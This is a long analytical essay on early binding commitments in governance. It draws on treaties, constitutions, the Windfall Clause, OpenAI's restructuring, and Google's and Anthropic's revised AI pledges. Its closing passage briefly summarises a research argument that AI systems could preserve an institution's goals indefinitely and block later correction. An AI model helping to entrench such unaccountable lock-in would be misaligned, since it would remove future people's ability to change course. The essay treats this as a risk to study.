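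Triggers need careful drafting. The Moon Agreement's threshold was so vague that a party could never be sure when it would have to negotiate. "An intelligence explosion has begun" has the same weakness, because the country furthest ahead would be the best placed to know and would have the most reason to deny it. A threshold of 1 per cent of the world economy would need a definition of what to count. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit organisation, put the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, which is already more than half of 1 per cent of world output. Most of that comes from satellites that provide services such as navigation and television to people on Earth. If the trigger counted those services, it could go off before anyone had mined an asteroid. If it counted only resources from space, the total would now be zero. Somebody will notice the difference, as Germany's lawyers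 did when they argued that the word "projectiles" did not cover a gas cloud.

The exception for science has a similar gap, since a probe that surveys another star's planets for research has also surveyed them for settlement.

In the earlier cases, countries could respond after a violation. Britain and France were able to retaliate with gas within months of the first gas attacks on their trenches, and members of the Seabed Authority can still refuse to buy an American company's metal. But a fast spacecraft sent to another star without permission might be impossible to catch, so those who launched it would have to break the rule only once. A clause on interstellar travel would therefore have to be enforced before launch, by inspecting anyone able to build such a craft, and governments would be much harder to persuade to accept inspections than to accept a sentence in a treaty.

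## How long do institutions usually last, and does an early start help?

Historians write about the Antarctic Treaty because it lasted and about the ban on gas shells because it failed. Such cases can't show how long an ordinary institution lasts, because hardly anyone writes about the ordinary ones. To find that out, researchers have to list every institution of a given kind and record what became of each.

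How long institutions last matters to anyone who wants to start early, because an institution set up thirty years before the stakes become high has to survive until then.

### Constitutions

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) counted 792 national constitutions since 1789. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 and suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years. Half had ended within 18 years, and only 19 per cent lasted 50. Constitutions lasted 32 years on average in Western Europe but only about 12 in Latin America.

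Their explanation starts with a leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids. She may give up the idea if she expects other people to resist. Otherwise she can amend the constitution or throw it out, and she is more likely to amend it if that is easy. The estimates fit this account. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Ratification by voters or an elected convention also helped, though only in democracies. Long constitutions lasted slightly longer than short ones, although Elkins and colleagues had expected them to be brittle. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), emphasises flexibility, inclusion and detail.

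However, a constitution can outlive the rules its drafters cared about. Brazil's constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, but in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. In the 1990s, presidents of Brazil and Argentina got their constitutions amended so that they could run again. Both constitutions survived, but neither president had to leave when the original rule required. Mexico's ban on re-election, which dates from 1917, has done better, but Congress relaxed it in the 1920s for a former president, Álvaro Obregón, and restored it only after his assassination.

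Norway has one of the oldest constitutions still in force. According to The Local, Ginsburg and Melton found that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years, and they credited the Norwegian constitution's long life to how easily parliament can change it. Parliament can't vote on a proposed amendment until after the next general election. This gives politicians a little of the uncertainty that Brennan and Buchanan wanted, since those who propose a change can't be sure who will hold the seats when it comes to a vote.

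### International organisations

Governments created 561 intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2005, counting only those with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, no longer existed. About half of these had lasted less than twenty years.

Of those deaths, 101 were closer to reorganisations, in which the organisation merged with another or a successor replaced it, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. Another 48 organisations stopped doing anything, and only four ended because their founding treaties expired. Major organisations last longer than minor ones. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major ones that have died since 1815.

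Many international organisations ended during political upheavals. A quarter of existing organisations ended in the 1930s and 29 per cent in the 1940s. The figure was 5 per cent in the 1980s, then 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading cause. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, one member's departure may make no difference to an organisation's survival, although several departures raise the risk that it will end. When a region's dominant power leaves, the remaining members may reform the organisation and make it stronger.

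Technical and scientific organisations were among the most likely to last. The International Telecommunication Union (1865) and the Universal Postal Union (1874) survived both world wars. Governments need them and seldom have much reason to fight over them, so their survival shows that cooperation can last while the stakes stay low, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when the stakes rise.

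The commissions that ran navigation on the Rhine and the Danube are closer to what Dafoe had in mind, because control of those rivers mattered a great deal in wartime. Both commissions were decades old in 1914 and survived the First World War, but the victors changed their terms. They removed Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from the Danube commission and added Britain, Italy and Belgium to the one for the Rhine.

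### Does age protect an institution?

Older organisations were less likely than young ones to die in any given year, and the same tended to be true of constitutions. This seems to favour an early start, because an institution could get through its most dangerous years while little depended on it. It might also build up expertise, and people might arrange their affairs around it.

But the same pattern would appear even if age gave no protection. Suppose that fifty new organisations each have a 10 per cent chance of ending in any year, another fifty have a 1 per cent chance, and these chances never change. The average risk starts at 5.5 per cent. After thirty years nearly all the fragile organisations have ended, so the average risk among the survivors has fallen to about 1.5 per cent.

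Of the 47 organisations that existed when the First World War began, 16 ended during the war or in the decade after it, and the older ones were no more likely to survive. This is a rough test with a small sample, but it provides no evidence that a long quiet period prepares an institution for a severe shock.

### Treaties with an end date

Governments often plan for a treaty to end. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of treaties from the United Nations register. The typical treaty had a fixed term and a clause that let members withdraw. More than 80 per cent of the economic treaties had an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

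Uncertainty seems to be one reason. In a working paper with the same title, Koremenos (2009) judged that 66 per cent of 145 treaties dealt with a problem whose future course the parties couldn't predict, including 80 per cent of the economic treaties and 48 per cent of the environmental ones. For example, when Denmark and Sweden agreed in 1974 to clean up the strait between them, neither knew how much pollution it could absorb, so neither knew how much complying would cost. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states use fixed terms more often when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, provided the cost isn't too high. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the choice also depends on existing laws and institutions.

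These findings pose a problem for the case for early agreement. In Moorhouse's model, uncertainty and risk aversion make a permanent deal attractive, but real governments that face both tend to choose temporary ones. Captain Crozier, for example, asked at The Hague for a five-year limit on the balloon ban.

A fixed term can help cooperation last if power shifts gradually. Coffee-exporting and coffee-importing countries signed a temporary agreement in 1962, and later versions in 1968, 1976 and 1983 adjusted the export quotas as conditions changed. But a temporary deal would be little use to a country that feared losing a race for AI, because the winner could wait for the deal to expire and decline to renew it. Governments that wanted protection against this would have to accept a much longer commitment than they usually do.

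### Offices for future generations

People who don't exist yet can't vote, sue or protest, so an institution that protects them lacks defenders like those who kept slavery out of Illinois. Several countries have created offices to represent future generations.

In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from the government and give an opinion on bills in most areas other than defence and foreign affairs. He could also ask for time to prepare that opinion, which in practice let him delay a bill. Some members of the Knesset complained about the cost and the interference. When Shoham's term ended in 2006 the Knesset appointed nobody to replace him, and in 2010 it abolished the commission. Its opponents had an easy task because the post stayed empty unless parliament acted. The Antarctic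 mining ban, by contrast, continues unless governments agree to end it.

Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, the following year. He could investigate complaints and go to court to stop environmental damage. In 2010 the Fidesz party won the two-thirds majority needed to write a new constitution. From January 2012 a single ombudsman replaced the existing four, and Fülöp became a deputy who had to work largely through the new chief. He resigned that year. The constitution that weakened his office also says that everyone must preserve natural resources for future generations.

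Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can review what public bodies do and recommend changes, and a body that rejects a recommendation has to publish its reasons. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway around Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. Ministers also cited the road's cost, so it is hard to tell how much Howe influenced the decision.

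The Welsh office can embarrass ministers but can't stop them, which may be why they have tolerated it. Three offices are too few to show that power shortens an office's life, and Hungary's new government reorganised many other institutions along with the Hungarian office.

### Promises that ask for little

Countries comply with most of the treaties they sign, even though violators usually go unpunished. Some scholars concluded from this in the 1990s that enforcement matters much less than people had thought. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom objected in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

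They compare the optimists to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and in a district that made no cuts. The players make few mistakes in either, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She hasn't noticed that her own orchestras may now be playing easier music.

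Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if each country would punish a violation for two periods. Even permanent retaliation can support a cut of only about 37 per cent.

An early agreement is unusual because it can become deeper after everyone has signed it. A ban on mining a worthless stretch of seabed requires no sacrifice unless someone finds a profitable deposit there. Signatories would then have to give up a lot, although the punishment for breaking the ban might be no greater, as if the tariff treaty's 5 per cent cut had become a 50 per cent cut. Decades of perfect compliance before the discovery are therefore very weak evidence about whether signatories will comply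 after it.

### Countries that would have complied anyway

Even a demanding treaty can look more effective than it is if governments sign only when they already plan to comply. Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept Article VIII of its charter promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

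Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among those that eventually signed the IMF's Article VIII, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, and the drop began about four years before they signed. The IMF generally urged countries to sign only after they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein concluded that the commitment itself had little effect.

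Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract willing countries and still make them keep their commitments when conditions change. A government might also lift its restrictions early because it is about to make a promise it would be embarrassed to break. They pointed out that von Stein's own model still showed an effect of about 13 percentage points, and that much of the gap between the two estimates came from other statistical choices. When they compared signatories with similar countries that hadn't signed, their result was close to the original.

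Selection should work differently for an early agreement, because a government that signs while the stakes are low can't be sure whether it will want to comply later. The signatories are therefore more likely to include governments that will eventually want to cheat, which would make later compliance more impressive but also less likely.

### What would a fair test look like?

To test whether an early start helps, a researcher would need to compare agreements on similar matters, some made before anyone knew what was at stake and some made afterwards. She would follow both groups as the stakes rose and measure what each party gave up by complying. She would have to count early agreements that ended before they mattered, as well as failed negotiations, because an early start might make agreement more likely without making it last.

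A few historical cases allow a rough comparison between acting early and acting late. Congress banned slavery north of the Ohio River before many settlers had arrived, but did not ban it south of the river, where people already held slaves. At The Hague, several great powers that had accepted the 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons refused to renew it once airships worked. Both cases suggest that agreement is easier to reach early. They are weaker evidence about whether early agreements last, because the south never had a ban to compare with the north's, and the first balloon ban expired before a major war could test it.

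Nobody seems to have made the comparison with a large sample. The nearest study is probably *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009), which examines how Article VIII affected a country's policy when its government moved from right to left after signing. The new government was less likely to share the preferences that had led its predecessor to sign. The commitment then had a weaker effect on policy, but the effect was still significant. This is evidence that a commitment can continue to influence policy after a government stops wanting to keep it, although a change of government creates a far weaker temptation to break a commitment than a newly discovered oil field does.

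There may be too few cases for a larger study. If 50 per cent of late agreements survived a rise in stakes and 70 per cent of early ones did, a researcher would need about 93 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. There may not be 93 early agreements whose stakes later rose sharply. The two groups could also differ in other ways, since governments probably agree early on the matters that divide them least.

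## What became of the early commitments made by AI developers?

Since Dafoe published his agenda in 2018, AI developers have made several commitments and the stakes have risen sharply. The three companies discussed here are a small sample, but they come from the field he was writing about. The most direct attempt to carry out his idea was a contract for sharing extreme profits, which he helped design.

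### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms bind themselves to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous relative to the world economy. Dafoe was a co-author. A firm would owe a higher percentage on each additional slice of profit, as with progressive income tax. The first two columns give the paper's illustrative rates, and the third shows what a firm would owe overall.

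| Annual profit as a share of world output | Owed on profit within this band | Owed on all profit at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 47% |

If a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, it owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion (about $24 billion) and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is about $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit.

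In 2020 that seemed very remote. Saudi Aramco was the only company in the world whose profits would have put it above the lowest band, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the third. They wanted firms to start paying small amounts well before then, partly so that the people distributing the money could settle their procedures while the stakes were low.

A remote obligation is also cheap to accept. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning enough by 2060 to trigger the obligation, after which it would pay $488 billion a year forever. Discounting at 10 per cent a year, they put the expected cost at about $649 million, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor had given in 2015.

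The low expected cost also matters legally. American directors have to act in their company's interest, and courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, expect corporate donations to be reasonable, which a gift of $488 billion might not be. But O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should judge the promise by what it was likely to cost when the directors made it. They compared it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5 billion, although investors had valued the whole company at about $100 million earlier that year. In return for its promise, a firm could expect to gain goodwill, easier recruitment and perhaps less risk of punitive taxes long before it paid anything.

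This reasoning explains why the offer doesn't stay cheap. If the same firm had a 10 per cent chance of reaching those profits within ten years, the same method would put the expected cost at about $170 billion, more than 250 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that "the clock is ticking" for this reason. They also noticed that directors who take their duties seriously will be more willing to sign the less they expect to win. The clause may therefore attract the firms that are least likely to pay.

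### Objections to the clause

A firm that has promised to give away up to half of its additional profit has less reason to pursue that profit, and investors may prefer a rival that has made no such promise. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested letting signatories raise money by issuing new shares with a prior claim on the windfall. That would reassure new investors, but a young firm could raise nearly all its money this way, leaving very little of the windfall subject to the clause.

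Firms might also try to evade the clause by moving profits to a subsidiary, but a contract could count the whole group's profits. They could sell the valuable technology to a firm that hadn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues were less confident about a firm powerful enough to intimidate judges or outmatch any opponent in court. One suggestion was to give the recipients access to the same AI the firm would use in its defence.

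In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the clause helps only once wealth is extremely concentrated. They would rather spread ownership, computing power and training beforehand. They also doubt that governments would let a company grow that large. The Bell telephone company's revenue peaked at about 0.4 per cent of world output, and the American government broke it up. However, they understate what the clause would raise. They say a company with profits of 10 per cent of world output would donate about 1.81 per cent of its profits, but 1.81 per cent is the donation as a share of world output. The company would donate about 18 per cent of its profits.

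### Would the leader want to stay?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models whether firms racing to build dangerous AI would gain by joining a windfall clause. In the model, each firm can go faster by taking less care, and a careless winner may cause a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. The clause, which takes effect only if every firm joins, requires the winner to give away much of the prize, so firms have less reason to cut corners.

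The main example has two firms, each of which thinks a win by the other would be half as bad as a disaster. Without a clause, the formulas give a 23 per cent chance of disaster. If both firms pledge the entire prize before either knows who is ahead, the risk falls to zero. Both can expect to gain as long as they value each dollar given away at 58 cents or more.

That supports acting early, but Bova and colleagues found that firms often have more reason to agree once they know who is ahead, because by then they can see how large a pledge they need. Suppose the firms value each donated dollar at 60 cents, and the leader's advantage is so small that it would run a 50 per cent risk of disaster without a pledge. Pledging 62.5 per cent of the prize would remove the risk. A leader that had already pledged the whole prize would want to renegotiate, but would still prefer that pledge to none.

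Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to leave an early clause, but their formulas suggest otherwise when the race isn't close. A leader that is far enough ahead can be careful anyway, so the clause only costs it money. In the two-firm example, with donated dollars worth 60 cents, the leader would prefer no clause to a full pledge about 72 per cent of the time. Firms in the model have a good reason to sign early, but a winner may still gain by breaking its promise.

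No major AI developer is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. One of them, however, had already adopted something similar.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing, so it set up a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) announced that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company. OpenAI expected later investors to have lower caps, but said it might update the structure "as the world changes".

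OpenAI's profit cap varied by investor. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps and that Microsoft was not in the first round. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects what is known, OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that it had fallen to single digits. In 2023, news outlets reported that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, but OpenAI did not publicly confirm this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 250 times by 2030 and about 9,500 times by 2050.

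In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a much larger change, under which a conventional company would run the business and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were already investigating. In a letter to California's attorney general the following May, OpenAI (2025) said that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman said the caps had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

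Competition is a weak reason for removing the caps on investors' profits. If competition keeps profits modest, investors will never reach their caps, so they lose nothing by keeping them. The caps matter only if OpenAI earns the enormous profits they were meant to share. A better argument is that OpenAI needed far more money than it had expected in 2019, and investors would provide it more readily in exchange for ordinary shares.

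OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion, according to its board chair (Taylor 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). It planned to spend an initial $25 billion on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the shares were 26 per cent of the company, and the Foundation would get more if the share price rose at least tenfold within fifteen years. It had previously held about 2 per cent, plus the right to all profits above the caps.

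The exchange makes the Foundation richer if OpenAI is merely very successful, but in a windfall the Foundation no longer receives the returns above investors' caps. Suppose an investor had put in $1 billion, with returns capped at ten times that amount, and the investment came to be worth $50 billion. Under the old terms, the investor would have kept $10 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $40 billion. Now the investor keeps all $50 billion, and the Foundation has only the value of its own shares. Outsiders can't calculate whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the old caps nor the number of extra shares.

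The Foundation has so far given away very little of its new wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put its 2025 grants at about $41 million, or roughly 0.02 per cent of its year-end holdings.

### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Either official could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, so OpenAI had to negotiate with both.

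The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what the state obtained. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that passes the company's own risk tests.

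OpenAI accepted similar terms in a memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025). It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to change the company's mission or give up its right to appoint directors. A court in San Francisco will settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. These terms are much firmer than a statement on a company's website, although they don't let the attorney general veto the changes.

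Before the reforms, OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees and legal advocates, pointed out that the reforms kept neither limit. It also noted that two-thirds of the shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any year. The campaign judged the outcome much better than OpenAI's first proposal, but still contrary to the charitable mission.

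Taylor defended the new structure as the strongest of its kind in the industry. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. It had arguably tried to in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal power to replace him, but the company could not operate without the employees who wanted him back.

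The Foundation's new board has little independence from the company either. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised at least two directors who did not, and it appointed the second about six weeks before the deadline.

By then OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public (Grinstein (2026), *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). A special class of share would let the Foundation control the board even if it sold its whole financial stake (Bracy (2026), *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). This would protect the Foundation's control from financial pressure, but that control would do little for the public if the directors think like the company's managers.

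### Promises that companies could change alone

Google made its best-known commitment in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. It published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It also said it would adapt its approach as it learned more.

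In February 2025, Google removed both promises. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the change in a post on Google's website. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together, including on national security. Google replaced the bans with more general promises of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

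In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic set out safety measures that it would need before training or releasing models with certain dangerous abilities. It committed to pause if its models advanced faster than its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It kept some commitments of its own, such as publishing reports on the risks from its models, and separately set out what it thought the whole industry should do.

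Anthropic's argument may be correct, but the company could equally have made it in 2023, when it already had rivals that had not promised to pause. The difference was that pausing had since become a real possibility. Google also cited competition when explaining its decision. Each company's commitment restrained only itself, so it could withdraw without anyone else's permission, and both did so as the consequences of falling behind grew.

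### A trust that still stands

Anthropic also has a structure that is harder to change. In October 2026, after the company filed to sell shares to the public, Fortune reported that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. The trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The founders lose that control once the number of them in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

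The trust's power has no end date, but the trust can be amended. When Anthropic first described it in 2023, the company said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The majority required would increase as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. The founders were making an unusually direct attempt to do what Dafoe suggested, which was to leave room to correct mistakes early and make changes harder later.

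Anthropic's trust has not been publicly tested. Nobody outside the company knows of a case in which the trustees overruled its managers on something important. The trust already existed when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, and it either supported the decision or did not prevent it. The directors it chooses still have to run a company that needs investors and staff.

Each of Anthropic's founders has separately pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake in the company. This is closer to a windfall commitment than anything Anthropic itself has promised. The new structure lets them give the stock away without losing their special vote or the control it gives them.

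### Is it still early?

AI companies are now large enough for such commitments to involve real money. The Foundation's 26 per cent stake implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, and EconoTimes put OpenAI's revenue in November 2026 at about $50 billion a year. World output was roughly $117 trillion in 2025, so a company bound by the Windfall Clause would start to owe money once its pre-tax profits passed about $117 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google, made about $132 billion after tax that year. If it had signed in 2020, it would now be making its first small payments, but its profits would have to be several times larger to reach the 20 per cent band.

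How early it is depends on who is making the agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close enough that none can be confident of finishing ahead, so each still has a reason to insure itself against losing. The United States and China are less evenly matched. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites may exaggerate the national gap, and computing power isn't the only thing that decides a race. But the difference gives American officials more reason to expect to win, and an equal split becomes less attractive to them as their confidence grows.

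No treaty or law settles the largest questions, including who would control superintelligent AI and how its owners would share a windfall with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to go public, which makes it more urgent to decide what they will owe. New shareholders will pay a price that assumes they can keep the profits, so directors will find it harder to justify adopting a windfall clause afterward.

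### Which commitments held?

| Commitment | Year made | Who could stop a change | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ban on AI for weapons | 2018 | Nobody outside Google | Dropped in 2025 |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | 2023 | Nobody outside Anthropic | Dropped in 2026 |
| OpenAI's profit cap | 2019 | Investors, or a court at an attorney general's request | Exchanged for shares in 2025 |
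| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | 2019 | A court at an attorney general's request | Kept in a weaker form |
| Anthropic's trust | 2023 | Trustees, unless enough stockholders overrule them | Still in place |

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was set by contract, but it did not last because the people who had signed the contract did not want to keep the cap. Investors would gain from its removal, and most of the nonprofit's directors were also responsible for a company that needed the investors' money. The public, which stood to lose, was not a party to the contract.

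The state attorneys general made more difference than anyone else. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the plan after they intervened. They could intervene only because OpenAI's founders had set it up as a charity in 2015, when it had no product and the founders gave up little by doing so. Ten years later, that decision gave two state officials power over a company worth about $500 billion. This is the best evidence from AI so far that a decision made when the stakes are low can still constrain a company once they are high.

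The officials did not insist on the cap, however, and they had their own interests. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to remain in California among the concessions the department won, alongside commitments on safety and the proper use of charitable assets. The memorandum mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for the state's economy. An attorney general has a reason not to push a company too hard when it benefits the state that much.

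## When does binding early do more harm than waiting, and what can design do about it?

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity when it had no product, and ten years later that choice gave two state officials some power over it. A bad founding choice can bind just as firmly. The US Constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited any amendment to that clause until then. Delegates had first proposed to protect the trade only until 1800. James Madison objected to the later date, arguing that twenty years would be long enough to do all the harm anyone feared.

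The stakes rose after 1793, when the cotton gin made slave-grown cotton far more profitable, and again in 1803, when the Louisiana Purchase opened new land to planters. South Carolina, which had suspended the slave trade, reopened it in 1803 and brought in about 40,000 Africans before the trade's constitutional protection ended. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. The Constitution's other protections for slavery, such as the rule that gave slave states extra seats in the House, had no end date and lasted until a civil war that killed at least 600,000 soldiers.

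The article on amendments has another exception, still in force, that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. In 1790 Virginia had about thirteen times as many people as Delaware, and California now has more than sixty times as many as Wyoming. The drafters settled a dispute between thirteen states in a way that also fixed the weight of votes in states that didn't yet exist.

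### The earth belongs to the living

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter from Paris in September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. In his view, the living hold the earth "in usufruct", meaning that they may use it and take what it produces but can't burden it for those who come next. He reasoned that if a man could charge his land with debts that outlived him, he could spend the income of several generations, and the land would belong to the dead.

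He then used a French mortality table to work out how long a law could fairly last. He calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would have died within 18 years and 8 months, after which most of the people who could have consented to a law would be dead. He rounded the figure up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should expire by then.

Jefferson argued that a new generation would find it much harder to repeal a law it dislikes than to let it lapse, because factions capture legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal has to get past various checks. He therefore found a law with a time limit "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

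Madison answered the following February in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He feared that regular expiry would create factions, and that a country which failed to renew its constitution in time would have no government at all. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, because nobody could be sure which rights would survive. He also denied that the living receive the earth free of obligations, since they inherit the improvements the dead made to it, and a debt that paid for repelling an invasion benefits later generations too. In his view, people who don't object to a law can be taken to accept it.

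Madison has the better argument about ordinary laws, which a majority can change. But advocates of early institutions want rules that only a huge majority can amend. Silence is poor evidence of consent to such a rule, because objecting would achieve nothing. Madison conceded part of the point, and said he would gladly see the principle adopted as a curb on laws that unjustly burden later generations.

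Half of all national constitutions have ended within 18 years, which is about as long as Jefferson wanted them to last, though many ended through coups and crises. His limit also depends on how long people live. If medicine one day kept most adults alive for centuries, his method would let a constitution last for centuries too, and the generation that wrote it would still be alive to defend it.

### Steering what nobody yet understands

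Jefferson's objection concerns the right to bind later people. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, raised a practical difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

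*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or leaded petrol. By the time people understood these harms, whole cities depended on cars.

Collingridge advised choosing options whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, such as many small power stations instead of a few enormous ones. He didn't think better forecasting would solve this problem. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that someone who can't predict the harm can't tell how much flexibility is worth buying. A regulator in 1908 who didn't know about smog could not have budgeted for measuring it. Croy concludes that developers should make some, but not necessarily all, of the available options easy to correct.

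The dilemma has been less severe in practice than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that new machines often cause harm in familiar ways, such as by burning fuel, so regulators can often predict their effects. Civil aviation is complicated and potentially deadly, but a limited number of skilled organisations run it with several layers of protection, and it has become extremely safe. AI is one of the article's harder cases because it is a loose collection of abilities whose effects depend on how people use them. According to the article, governments may have to restrict such technologies before they understand them, provided they can later tighten or loosen the restrictions.

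Waiting for better information can also make a good policy useless. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI to a pandemic, in which closing a border works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. But early rules can reach too far, as some early attempts to regulate cyberspace did, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance. The review adds that AI mostly speeds up activities that existing laws already cover.

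The Collingridge dilemma applies to institutions as well as technologies. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, warns that new AI agencies will be hard to change once governments set them up, and that officials facing a surprise tend to rely on existing rules. So an agency's designers have the most influence over it before anyone has seen it work.

### Rules that could last indefinitely

Until now, even the worst institutions have eventually ended, because rulers died, officials lost their enthusiasm, or rivals invaded. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these causes. An institution could store its goals digitally, with enough copies to prevent errors from accumulating. AI systems could apply those goals to new cases and check one another against the originals. If the institution also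 had no serious rival, they think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more.

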